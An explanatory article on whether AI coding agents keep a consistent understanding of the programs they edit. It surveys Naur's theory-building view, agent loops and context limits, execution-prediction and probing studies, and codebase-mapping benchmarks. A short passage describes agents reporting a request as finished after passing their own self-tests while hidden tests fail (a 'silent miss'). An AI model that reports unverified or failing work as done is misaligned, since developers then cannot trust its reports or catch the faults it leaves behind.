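# Can AI-written code be trusted to follow a consistent understanding of the system?

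## What is a mental model of a program, and where could a coding agent keep one?

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes other programs on request. It is built around a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of both. Ordinary software around the model lets it read and edit files and run commands. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, date the first coding agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. They cite an estimate that annualized spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

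Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, estimated that professional programmers spent more than half their time changing existing programs, most often code that someone else had written. To make a change safely, a programmer has to know what the parts of the system are, how they connect, what must stay true and why. Researchers call this knowledge a mental model of the program. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, define it as an "internal, working representation of the software under consideration". Applied to a coding agent, the term means whatever information about the system the agent's edits rely on, and implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life.

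A small invented program for a shop gives an idea of what such a model contains. It has three files.

```python
# catalog.py
PRICES = {"mug": 1250, "plate": 1800}

# cart.py
from catalog import PRICES
def total(items):
    return sum(PRICES[item] for item in items)

# receipt.py
from cart import total
def receipt(items):
    return f"Total: ${total(items) / 100:.2f}"
```

The first file lists prices, the second adds up a basket, and the third prints the total, so one mug comes out as $12.50. The mug's price, 1250, is in cents, but the only sign of this is the division by 100 in `receipt.py`, and the reason for using cents isn't written anywhere. Computers usually approximate decimal fractions such as 0.10, so adding dollar amounts can introduce small errors that adding whole cents does not. "All prices are stored in whole cents" is an invariant, a condition that must stay true across the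 system whatever else changes.

### Naur's theory building view

Peter Naur made the classic argument that this knowledge matters more than the program text in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the real product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that code and documentation are secondary. Naur took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. To have the theory of Newton's mechanics, for example, a person must know its general laws and also recognize that they apply to both a pendulum and a planet.

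According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can therefore do three things. They can explain how each part of the program text corresponds to something in the world (1250 is the price on the mug's shelf label). They can justify why the part is as it is (whole cents avoid rounding errors). And they can respond to a request for a change by seeing which of the program's existing facilities it resembles. Naur emphasized this last ability most. He held that no set of rules could capture the resemblance, just as none captures how people recognize a face, so on this view nobody can write the theory down in full.

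Naur thought a program decays when programmers who lack its theory change it. A programmer can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches stuck onto it, and Naur thought only someone who had the theory could tell them apart.

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler for a language L. Group B needed one for a modest extension of L on a different computer and decided to start from A's. By contract, B received the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from A. During the design phase, B sent its proposals to A for review. In several major cases, B had ignored facilities already built into the compiler and proposed patches that would have destroyed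 its power and simplicity. Members of A spotted these cases at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, and B got the compiler it wanted. Later, other programmers in B's organization took over the compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

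A's documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, but B, which had the documentation and was highly motivated, still did not see that it applied. Similarly, in a second case, programmers who had worked for years on an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines diagnosed faults from their own knowledge and the annotated code. Other groups, with full documentation and training, kept running into difficulties that the veterans cleared up easily.

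Still, these are two anecdotes without comparison groups. The programmers who spoiled the compiler may have been hurried, or may not have read the documents at all. Naur's conclusions go well beyond these cases. He says that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory dissolves, even if the program keeps running, and that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Researchers disagree about whether this rules out language models. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes another view, that good prose can convey a program's theory.

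Psychological studies describe a programmer's knowledge of a program as layered. In Pennington's experiments, with eighty and then forty professionals, programmers first understood a program as the order in which its steps run, and their task goals seemed to influence which relations dominated later. Von Mayrhauser and Vans distinguish a model of the program's control flow, one of what the code represents in the world, and a top-down one that starts from expectations about familiar kinds of software. They report that programmers switch among all three.

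### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and controls what text it receives. Anthropic makes this distinction for its own product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose the shop's developer asks for a flat shipping fee of $4.99. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the developer's request into a prompt, and sends it to the language model. The model replies with either a message to the developer or a request to use a tool, for instance to print `cart.py`. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. The model may then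 request an edit, then a test run, and so on, possibly hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model replies with a message instead of another tool request.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. But the basic loop doesn't require verification. Unless the developer has set up the harness to run checks automatically, tests run only if the language model generates a call to run them, and a message such as "I added the shipping fee" ends the turn whether or not they have run.

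The context is the text available to the language model at a given step. Codex resends the full conversation with every request, keeping the old prompt unchanged at the front so that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation. As a result, if the agent prints a file at step 3 and rewrites it at step 20, the old printout is still in the context, unchanged, at step 21. It has become a stale record, a passage that described the code correctly when the agent read it but no longer does. A harness can add a warning. According to Anthropic, Claude Code inserts a note when a file that the agent read earlier changes on disk.

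Context is also limited by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text for one request, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) and including the reply. The window holds 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Fable models and for Opus 4.6 and later. Instructions, file contents, command outputs and earlier replies all count toward this limit. When space runs short, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the long record with a much shorter one. In Claude Code this is a summary that keeps the developer's requests and key pieces of code, though early detailed instructions may be lost. The harness then rereads up to five of the files the agent had used, choosing the most recently modified, but for any file above 5,000 tokens it restores only the file's location. An agent that has just worked through thirty files therefore continues with a summary and the full text of at most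 five of them.

A new session of Claude Code starts without the earlier conversation. Apart from any notes the harness loads, the agent is in roughly the same position as the compiler's later programmers. It has the program text and any existing documents, but no one from group A to consult unless the developer fills that role.

### Where the knowledge can sit

An agent's knowledge of a system could be in four places, and they differ in how long they last and how they go wrong.

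Parametric memory is what the language model retains from training. It covers popular programming languages, widely used libraries and common practices, such as storing money in cents, as many shop programs do. It cannot contain a private program that was never in the training data. It also doesn't change after training, so the agent adds nothing to it by reading the shop's code. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) calls it unreliable for unfamiliar programming interfaces, the sets of functions that a library offers to other programs.

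The current context is more exact. If `catalog.py` is in it, the language model can read the number 1250 directly. But the context is temporary, and it may contain outdated records alongside current ones.

Written notes outlast the session. Claude Code loads a file called `CLAUDE.md`, where developers put instructions and conventions. It also saves its own notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. A note such as "prices are in whole cents" would fit easily, but nothing forces anyone to correct it when it stops being true.

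The last place an agent could keep a mental model is in the code and its tests. Monperrus (2026) argues in *Knowledge as Code* that knowledge in this form has an advantage over prose and over the weights of a language model, because a machine can check it by running it. That seems right for facts about behaviour, but running the code helps less with Naur's justifications. For example, running the shop program shows that a mug costs $12.50, but not why the programmer chose cents.

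When an agent writes an edit, only its context and its parametric memory can supply the facts it needs. Notes and files influence the edit only once their text is in the context. Mohammadi and colleagues base their account on these two channels and define an edit's coherence debt as the number of facts it depends on that neither channel supplies. If an agent adds the shipping fee to `cart.py` without having seen a price, a note about prices or the division by 100, the edit has a debt of at least one, unless the agent happens to know the missing fact from training.

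### Consistent with what?

An agent's understanding can be consistent in one sense but not in others. "Belief" here is shorthand for the assumptions implicit in an agent's answers and edits.

The simplest kind is agreement with the existing code. Suppose the code stores prices in cents, but the agent takes them to be in dollars and adds 4.99 to a basket containing one mug. The total becomes 1250 + 4.99 = 1254.99, and the program runs without an error message but prints a receipt for $12.55 instead of $17.49.

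Whether the agent's beliefs agree with each other is a separate question from whether they match the code. The agent might correctly add the shipping fee as 499 in `cart.py` and then, when asked to waive the fee on orders above $50, write the condition `total(items) > 50` in `receipt.py`. It assumed cents in the first edit and dollars in the second, so every order above 50 cents now ships free. An observer can find this conflict by comparing the two assumptions, without knowing which is correct. An agent that assumed dollars everywhere would pass that comparison and still be wrong about the code.

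An agent also has to update its mental model after a change. The shop starts to sell screws at 0.4 cents each, so the developer asks for prices in tenths of a cent. The agent rewrites `catalog.py`, where the mug becomes 12500. Its belief that prices are in cents was accurate until its own edit made it false. If it keeps working from the earlier printout and leaves the division by 100 in `receipt.py`, the mug costs $125.00 instead of $12.50.

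Finally, the agent's understanding may not match what the developer intends. Suppose prices are again stored in whole cents, and the developer asks for a sale at 15% off. The mug now costs 1062.5 cents, which breaks the invariant, so the agent has to round. Rounding up to 1063 gives a discount of 14.96%, slightly less than the shop advertised, and the developer would have wanted 1062. The agent could not learn this from the three files, even if it knew every line. The answer has to come from the developer or from a specification, which is a description, in prose or a formal language, of what the code should do.

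Programmers usually write tests so that a computer can check such expectations. Monperrus defines a test as a program that runs other code and compares the result with an expectation written in the test. For the sale, a test could require that one mug cost exactly 1062 cents. The comparison is automatic, but somebody has to choose the number, and if they wrote 1063 by mistake, a program that charged the wrong price would pass.

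A self-test, which the agent chooses or writes to judge its own work, may share the agent's mistake. Researchers who want an independent verdict therefore grade the code with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see. For example, the agent might round up, write a self-test that expects 1063, and report the sale as finished when that test passes, but the hidden test would fail. A request that the agent reports as done although its hidden tests fail is called a silent miss.

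A regression is behaviour that worked before an edit and fails after it, like the receipt that used to show $12.50 and shows $125.00 after the switch to tenths of a cent. Developers rerun the old tests after each change to catch regressions, but this only catches regressions in behaviour that a test covers. A chain is a sequence of requests in which the agent carries out each one on the code left by the previous one. If the tests miss a regression, the next request starts from code that contains it.

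## Do language models understand what code does?

Programmers who use coding agents every day disagree about whether language models have a mental model of any program at all. In August 2025 Conrad Irwin of Zed, which makes a code editor, argued the sceptical case in *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software*. Irwin says good engineers repeatedly form a mental model of the requirements, write code, form a second mental model of what the code actually does, and compare the two to decide which needs changing. Language models write code well, Irwin says, and can repair it once somebody has identified the fault, but they cannot "maintain clear mental models". As evidence, Irwin says that agents assume the code they wrote works, guess whether a failing test means the code or the test is wrong, and sometimes delete everything and start again. Irwin blames language models' tendency to overlook what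 is missing from their context, give too much weight to whatever came last in it, and invent details.

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, goes further and argues that no amount of training on text can give a language model a theory of a program. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and in Naur's view that text is only a by-product of the theory in the programmers' heads. According to Dave, a language model that explains a program correctly therefore only seems to have a theory of it.

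Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, accepts Naur's thesis but rejects this conclusion. Agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works and attempts to confirm or disprove them. When Goedecke and an agent look for the same bug, the agent sometimes finds it first. Goedecke doesn't believe anyone can debug a million-line codebase without building a theory of it, whether "real" or synthetic. These may only be local theories, good enough for one change as long as nobody stacks too many such changes. According to Goedecke, agents can't retain these theories, so each new session starts from scratch. Goedecke also reports rejecting about 80% of what agents produce at first glance, because it doesn't fit Goedecke's own picture of the system.

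Having a mental model of a program at some moment is different from keeping that model accurate as the work goes on. Correct answers that aren't already in the agent's context would be evidence that it has a model. Suppose a developer raises the price of the shop's mug to 1300 cents and asks what total will appear on the receipt for two mugs. An agent that answers $26.00 without running anything has got something right about how the three files fit together, and it should give the same answer after someone renames every function. To test whether the agent keeps its model accurate, the developer would ask again twenty edits later, or the next morning in a new session, and check whether the answer matches the code at that point.

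Irwin's complaint is mostly that models don't keep their understanding of a program as it changes, so no experiment on a single unchanging program can refute it. Dave doubts that they understand the program at all, but it is hard to say what could count against this view, since Dave treats every correct explanation as mere appearance. The practical question of whether an edit is safe depends on whether the model's answers and edits are correct, which researchers can measure.

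### Predicting what a program returns

The most direct test of whether a language model understands what code does is execution prediction. Researchers give the model a program and an input, and it has to predict the output without running any code. Here is a five-line example.

```python
def add_up(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total = total - total % 10 + p
    return total
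```

The expression `total % 10` is the remainder after dividing by ten, so the fourth line rounds the running total down to a multiple of ten before adding the next price. For the input `[12, 7, 25]`, the total becomes 12, then 10 + 7 = 17, then 10 + 25 = 35, which the function returns. Someone who relied only on the names `add_up` and `total` would answer 44, the plain sum.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. In January 2024, the best language model tested, GPT-4, predicted 81% of outputs correctly when it wrote out its reasoning first. It scored 75% on the reverse task, finding an input that leads to a given output. Scores on the benchmark are now close to the maximum. In September 2025, a much smaller language model from Meta scored 94.3% on predicting outputs. *Codoku* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, working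 as an agent in a harness called OpenCode, solved all 1,600 tasks. But an agent can run the functions, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it predicted the results.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a harder task, without tools. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case has a short run and a long run of the same program. In one case, a loop works through a string of zeros and ones. The short input has five characters and the long one has 1,002, and the correct final output for the long input is 251502. The models were also asked for the values of several variables partway through the long run and just after the loop ended.

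| Language model and setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM 5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
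| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |

Across all four tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 63.8% with reasoning, which means generating intermediate steps before answering, and 8.6% without it. So most of these language models need to work through a program's run step by step to use whatever they have learned about execution.

The scores on long runs are harder to interpret. The researchers compared 2,397 pairs of answers in which only the input changed, and on the longer input 528 correct answers became wrong while 147 wrong ones became correct. But longer inputs also bring larger numbers and different paths through the code, so length alone may not be the cause. One wrong digit after a thousand passes through a loop also doesn't show that a language model misread the loop, since a careful programmer would probably make a mistake somewhere too. The worst results came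 from a single routine in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, where the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions and the other six settings answered none.

### Training on executions instead of text

Language models mostly learn code as text, from top to bottom. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) tried to teach one what code does when it runs. The model, Code World Model, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its training data included execution traces, which list each line as it runs and the values of the local variables. A trace of `add_up` would show `total` going from 0 to 12, 17 and 35, next to the line responsible for each change. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions and the tests of real software projects. They also added 3 million recordings of agents working in such projects.

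To see what each ingredient contributed, the team trained smaller versions with 8 billion parameters. Adding traces raised output prediction on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, but left the score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix 500 real problems reported in Python projects, almost unchanged (18.6% to 18.4%). Only the recordings of agents at work raised the SWE-bench score, to 22.1%. This suggests that a model's ability to follow a program may be a poor guide to its ability to repair one, although it is a single comparison on a small language model, measured before the final stage of training.

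In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) examined CWM's errors. Strings (pieces of text in a program) made up 46% of the correct outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani traces this to the way the input is divided into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but `a-.-.b` is divided at different points and doesn't contain that token, so CWM fails to split the text at the separator. CWM got all 70 cases right when Rahmani nested five operations on numbers, lists or other non-string types, but 25% right with five nested string operations.

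Rahmani also had CWM track five variables through long series of reassignments. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because CWM miscopied the next command and then correctly updated the variables according to the miscopied version. When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. Neither kind of failure seems to come from misunderstanding what the commands mean. An accuracy score alone doesn't show whether a wrong prediction came from how the network receives text or from losing its place.

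### Changing a program's appearance but not its behaviour

Correct predictions are ambiguous as well, because a language model could get `binomialCoefficient(3, 2)` right by recognizing the name and recalling the formula, without following the code. To distinguish recall from following the code, researchers rewrite a program so that it looks different but behaves identically. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes several ways to do this by changing only the names. Functions and variables can become `method1` and `var1`, or get misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

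Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, used exactly this binomial function as an example. With the original name, the language model identified the formula and stated the answer, 3. After the researchers renamed everything and inserted code that does nothing, it went through the branches and the arithmetic one at a time and again reached 3. It could do the work, in other words, but took the shortcut when there was one. (A language model's written explanation isn't a reliable record of how it arrived at an answer, so this is suggestive at most.)

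The rewrites lowered accuracy on larger sets of Java programs. Rong and colleagues asked language models whether statements about a program's output were true or false, so guessing would score 50%. On one of their two sets, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76.5% to 64.0% and the larger Qwen2.5-14B from 94.6% to 85.3%. Both models are small and old, and the size of the drop may not carry over to current ones. The drop shows that part of the original score depended on the code's appearance. It doesn't show that language models lack something programmers have, because people also do worse on code disguised in this way, as Rong and colleagues point out.

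Bigger language models can be misled by names too. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed readable code from a scrambled version. When the scrambled code contained wrong but plausible names, the model kept them in the reconstruction. In the shop, a variable called `price_dollars` that holds cents could mislead a model in the same way, and a later agent would then find the false name in the new code as well.

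The closest test to everyday work is *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), which rewrites the whole repositories behind SWE-bench Verified without changing the task or the program's behaviour. The rewrites cover four levels, and changing names is only one part. Agents solved fewer problems on the rewritten repositories, and the fewest when all four levels were applied. The original repositories are public and popular, so language models have probably seen them in training. Some of what appears to be understanding of a codebase on this benchmark is therefore memory from training of how that codebase normally looks, which won't help with a company's private code.

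### Looking inside the network

All of this evidence concerns outputs, but researchers can also examine the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A language model computes these in a series of layers, each adjusting the numbers from the layer before. In probing, researchers record activations while the network processes a program, label each recording with a fact such as "`total` is now 17", and train a separate, simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the fact from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the probe succeeds on programs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that fact.

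In an early study of this kind, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 random programs for Karel, a simulated robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Each program was a list of six to ten commands such as `move` and `turnRight`, with no loops or branches. In the training text, each program was preceded by five pairs of grids showing the states before and after a run, but never the states in between. Jin and Rinard then had the model write programs and probed it for the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it after each command. A linear probe reached 63% on a combined measure of the three, and a small neural network probe reached up to 82%.

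The activations might hold only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's movements from that list. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant. They recomputed where the robot would be if, say, `turnRight` moved it forward, and trained new probes on the same activations to recover these false positions. If the activations held only a list, the false meanings should have been about as easy to learn as the true ones, but accuracy fell from 79% to 67% for one type of probe and from 63% to 53% for the linear one. So the network had learned something about the robot's actual position from text that never stated it. This counts against the strongest form of Dave's argument, at least for a toy language.

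Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, applied the method to agents that edit real projects. They recorded 22,714 runs by two language models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, with a median of 52 steps per run. They used linear probes to predict whether the current code would pass the benchmark's tests. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen working version above a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best probes scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. Other probes could detect regressions, scoring up to 0.75 for Laguna and slightly higher for Qwen. For Laguna, the researchers also tried to predict whether the code would pass after later edits that the agent had not yet written. At 25 steps ahead, the score fell to about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other.

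Silva and colleagues conclude that agents maintain an internal representation of the program and of edits still to come, but the result may have a weaker explanation. The activations also reflect the task description and any test results the agent has just read. A probe could predict failure fairly well, both now and 25 steps later, from a signal that the task looks hard. The researchers found that probes trained on shuffled labels fall to 0.5, but that only rules out a probe that finds patterns in noise. Predicting whether the tests will pass also falls far short of showing that the agent represents the facts a safe edit depends on, such as which files assume that prices are in cents.

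A probe is separate from the network, so even a perfect one may find information that the network never uses. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could find with what the network could use, testing short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At each layer, they trained a probe to find the correct digit. They also copied the activations from that layer into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but no code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. If the answer was correct, the network could use the information in those activations. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe typically found the answer first, and the network needed another 10.7 layers on average, more than a third of its depth, before it could use that information.

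Sometimes the network never brought the answer into usable form. When programs had one level of functions calling other functions, the network brought the answer into usable form and kept it to the end in 61.1% of cases. With three levels, it did so in only 2.5%, although the probe could find the answer at about the same depth in the network. In other cases the network had a usable answer but later layers spoiled it, and copying the earlier activations back in restored the right digit about 48% of the time. An agent could likewise carry the information that prices are in cents and still write 4.99.

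### From one program to a whole system

These experiments make it hard to argue that language models only imitate the look of code. Models can follow programs they have never seen, though errors increase as runs get longer, and in some cases their activations track what the program is doing. But almost all the evidence comes from small programs that fit entirely in the context. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier execution benchmarks, which mostly use single functions or extracted fragments, and introduces SWE-FLUX, a benchmark that covers whole repositories.

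In a repository, unlike a five-line function, an agent has to find the relevant files before it can reason about them, and it changes them while it works. Being poor at predicting what code will do matters less there, because an agent that isn't sure what a function returns can run it. But running `receipt.py` only gives the result for one basket, and the agent still has to work out which other files would break if the unit changed. A later Zed post, *We're Not Building AI Features for the Money*, gives an example of how this can go wrong. It reports that language models write tests and spot edge cases about as well as its author does, but that heavy use of agents on a new database produced code that "smelled correct" and fell apart once the team began to build on it.

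## How accurate a map of an unfamiliar codebase can an agent build?

To judge what an edit might break, an agent has to know which files depend on which. Most benchmarks check only an agent's final code, which can be correct through a lucky guess as well as through understanding the system. *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?* (Sapunov, 2026) introduced Theory of Code Space, a benchmark that tests this understanding directly. The agent explores an unfamiliar codebase and repeatedly writes down its current map of the system.

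### Codebases with a known answer

To score agents' maps against a correct one, Sapunov wrote a program that generates small Python codebases along with a full list of their connections. Each codebase has 27 to 30 files and passes data through a series of stages, called a pipeline. The stages have uninformative names such as `mod_a.py`, there is no documentation, and a few leftover files play no part in the pipeline. Since the code is new, an agent can't remember it from training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, agents without such memory to help them scored 6.0% to 14.4% lower and spent most of their extra steps searching and exploring.

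The three codebases in the experiment have 224 connections of four kinds:

- 150 are imports, like the line `from cart import total` in the shop program.
- 39 are calls, where one file uses a function from another.
- 19 run through configuration. A settings file lists the stages, and the program loads them from that list, so no import line names them.
- 16 are data flows, where one stage's output becomes another's input. Stages may not import each other, so an agent has to work this out from the file that runs the pipeline and the stages themselves.

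An agent that recorded only imports would miss a third of the connections. Each codebase also contains 15 or 16 planted invariants, such as the rule that stages may not import each other.

The agent has 20 actions, which it can spend on listing directories, opening files, searching, or inspecting a function or class. After every three actions, the harness asks for the current map as structured data. The map covers the files, their purposes and connections, the invariants, and how confident the agent is. A simplified entry for the shop might look like this:

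```json
{"file": "cart.py", "purpose": "adds up a basket",
 "connections": [{"to": "catalog.py", "kind": "import"}],
 "confidence": 0.9}
```

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of connections on the map that really exist. Recall is the share of existing connections that appear on the map. Either is easy to maximize alone. An agent could get perfect precision by listing one connection it is sure of, or perfect recall by listing every possible pair of files. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high:

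F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.983 and a recall of 0.502, so almost everything on its maps was right, but half of the connections were missing. Its F1 is 2 × 0.983 × 0.502 / (0.983 + 0.502) = 0.66, compared with an ordinary average of 0.74.

For comparison, three simple programs without a language model explored the same codebases. One opened files at random, one followed imports from file to file, and one started with the configuration files. The table shows the results for the final maps, with recall for each kind of connection.

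| Explorer | F1, connections | Imports | Calls | Configuration | Data flows | F1, invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.676 | 69% | 15% | 100% | 31% | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.664 | 56% | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0.778 |
| Program: configuration first | 0.577 | 58% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Program: random files | 0.538 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.470 | 47% | 18% | 37% | 0% | 0.517 |
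| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.321 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.423 |
| Program: follow imports | 0.293 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.242 | 12% | 8% | 53% | 0% | 0.376 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.147 | 11% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0.125 |

Only two of the six language models mapped the connections better than the best simple program, and two did worse than all three simple programs. Opening files at random worked surprisingly well because 20 actions cover much of a 30-file codebase. With 10 actions, the random program scored 0.056 and the configuration-first program scored 0.175. In a real codebase with thousands of files, choosing which files to open would matter far more.

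The language models did better on everything that requires interpreting the code, where the simple programs found no calls, data flows or invariants. But even the best language model found only 18% of the calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no data flows even though it had opened the file that runs the pipeline.

Some of these misses, and some of the wrong entries, may come from the scoring, which Sapunov says penalizes correct relationships described at the wrong level of detail. Of 40 incorrect connections on Gemini 2.5 Flash's maps, the model made up only two. In 45% of them, the code imports a function and then calls it, and the model listed both the import and the call, which is a reasonable reading of loosely worded instructions.

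### Maps that lost correct entries

Some maps got worse as the agent read more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 score of about 0.33 after nine actions, but its next map dropped 12 correct connections. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five components it had looked at most recently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, never lost a correct connection.

The earlier maps stayed in the context, so Gemini 2.5 Pro left out connections it could have copied from its previous answer. Sapunov suggests that some models respond to each request by summarizing the architecture from scratch instead of updating the previous map. If so, a map with missing connections may be weak evidence of what the model could still work out. An agent that relied on its latest map would still be working from a worse one.

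### Exploring, reading everything and keeping the map

Further runs with two of the models varied how the models received the code and what happened to their earlier maps. The table gives F1 scores.

| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex, connections | GPT-5.3-Codex, invariants | Gemini 2.5 Flash, connections | Gemini 2.5 Flash, invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores, earlier maps stay in context | 0.676 | 0.739 | 0.469 | 0.516 |
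| Receives every file at once | 0.457 | 0.757 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| Receives a recorded exploration | 0.665 | 0.752 | 0.561 | 0.665 |
| Receives files chosen using the correct map | 0.737 | 0.683 | 0.641 | 0.349 |
| Explores, writes only a final map | 0.538 | 0.570 | 0.480 | 0.273 |
| Explores, harness removes earlier maps | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.401 | 0.481 |

GPT-5.3-Codex mapped connections much better when it explored the codebase than when it received every file at once, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with every file at once. Sapunov thinks the full set of files may have overloaded GPT-5.3-Codex, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Gemini seems to have struggled with exploration partly because of the files it chose. Its score rose from 0.469 to 0.561 when it received the recording of GPT-5.3-Codex's exploration, and both models mapped connections better with files chosen for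 them than with files they chose themselves. The chosen files didn't help with invariants. Both models found the most invariants when they could see the whole codebase, which makes sense because these rules span many files.

Keeping earlier maps in the context raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score for connections by 0.14 F1 compared with writing only a final map, but made no real difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini's score for invariants rose from 0.273 to 0.516, but it also reached 0.481 when the harness deleted each map after the model wrote it. Most of that gain may therefore come from having to look for invariants along the way rather than from the saved maps.

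### What these scores can support

The wording of the request affected the results about as much as the choice of model. With the first wording, every model scored zero on invariants. After Sapunov defined the fields and added worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.778. The new wording also made GPT-5.3-Codex the best model at mapping connections. Its score rose from 0.564 to 0.676, while Claude's, previously the highest, rose from 0.639 to 0.664.

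Each model explored each of the three codebases only once, so small differences in the tables mean little. All the codebases share one design and one language, and newer language models have since replaced the six in the experiment. The written map is also an imperfect measure of the information a model has about the code, because a model may use facts in its edits that it never lists, and writing the map can change how it explores. On one codebase, the better-worded request led GPT-5.3-Codex to open four more stages, apparently because its own map made the gaps visible.

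The codebases never changed during the published tests, which is the biggest omission for anyone who wants an agent to edit code. Sapunov built a test in which the agent learns of a change to the architecture and has to revise its map, but had not run it when the results came out. The scores therefore measure how well agents map a system, but not whether they notice when the map goes out of date.

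### Code an agent reads and code it uses

An agent can also open the right file and then not use it. *ContextBench* (2026) tried to measure this on 1,136 real programming problems from 66 repositories. Experienced developers started from the known fix for each problem and traced the code it depended on, keeping the selection as small as they could. A selection counted as sufficient if GPT-5, given only that code, produced a fix that passed the tests in at least one of five attempts. If GPT-5 kept failing, more annotators worked on the selection and agreed on a final version.

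The harness recorded all the code an agent looked at, and the agent had to list the code it had used before submitting its fix. The "usage drop" is the percentage of the necessary code the agent saw that it left off this list. For example, an agent that sees 80 necessary lines and lists 60 of them has a drop of 25%. The drop was 17.9% for GPT-5, 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.5% for Devstral 2. On a subset of 500 problems, Gemini and Devstral also solved fewer (36.4% and 40.2%) than GPT-5 (47.2%) and Claude (53.0%).

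*ContextBench* interprets the drop as a failure to retain or use what the agent found. But the agent writes the list itself, so the list may be incomplete, like the maps in *Theory of Code Space*, and the agent may have relied on files it left out.

One of the benchmark's case studies is more convincing because it follows the agent's actions. Django, a Python framework for websites, had a bug that made it ignore a time-zone setting for some databases. The agent, running in a harness called OpenHands, was asked to fix the bug and searched for a function name that occurs only in the code for the MySQL database. It had seen parallel folders for SQLite and Oracle in a directory listing but never followed them up. It reproduced the bug in SQLite, then fixed it only for MySQL.

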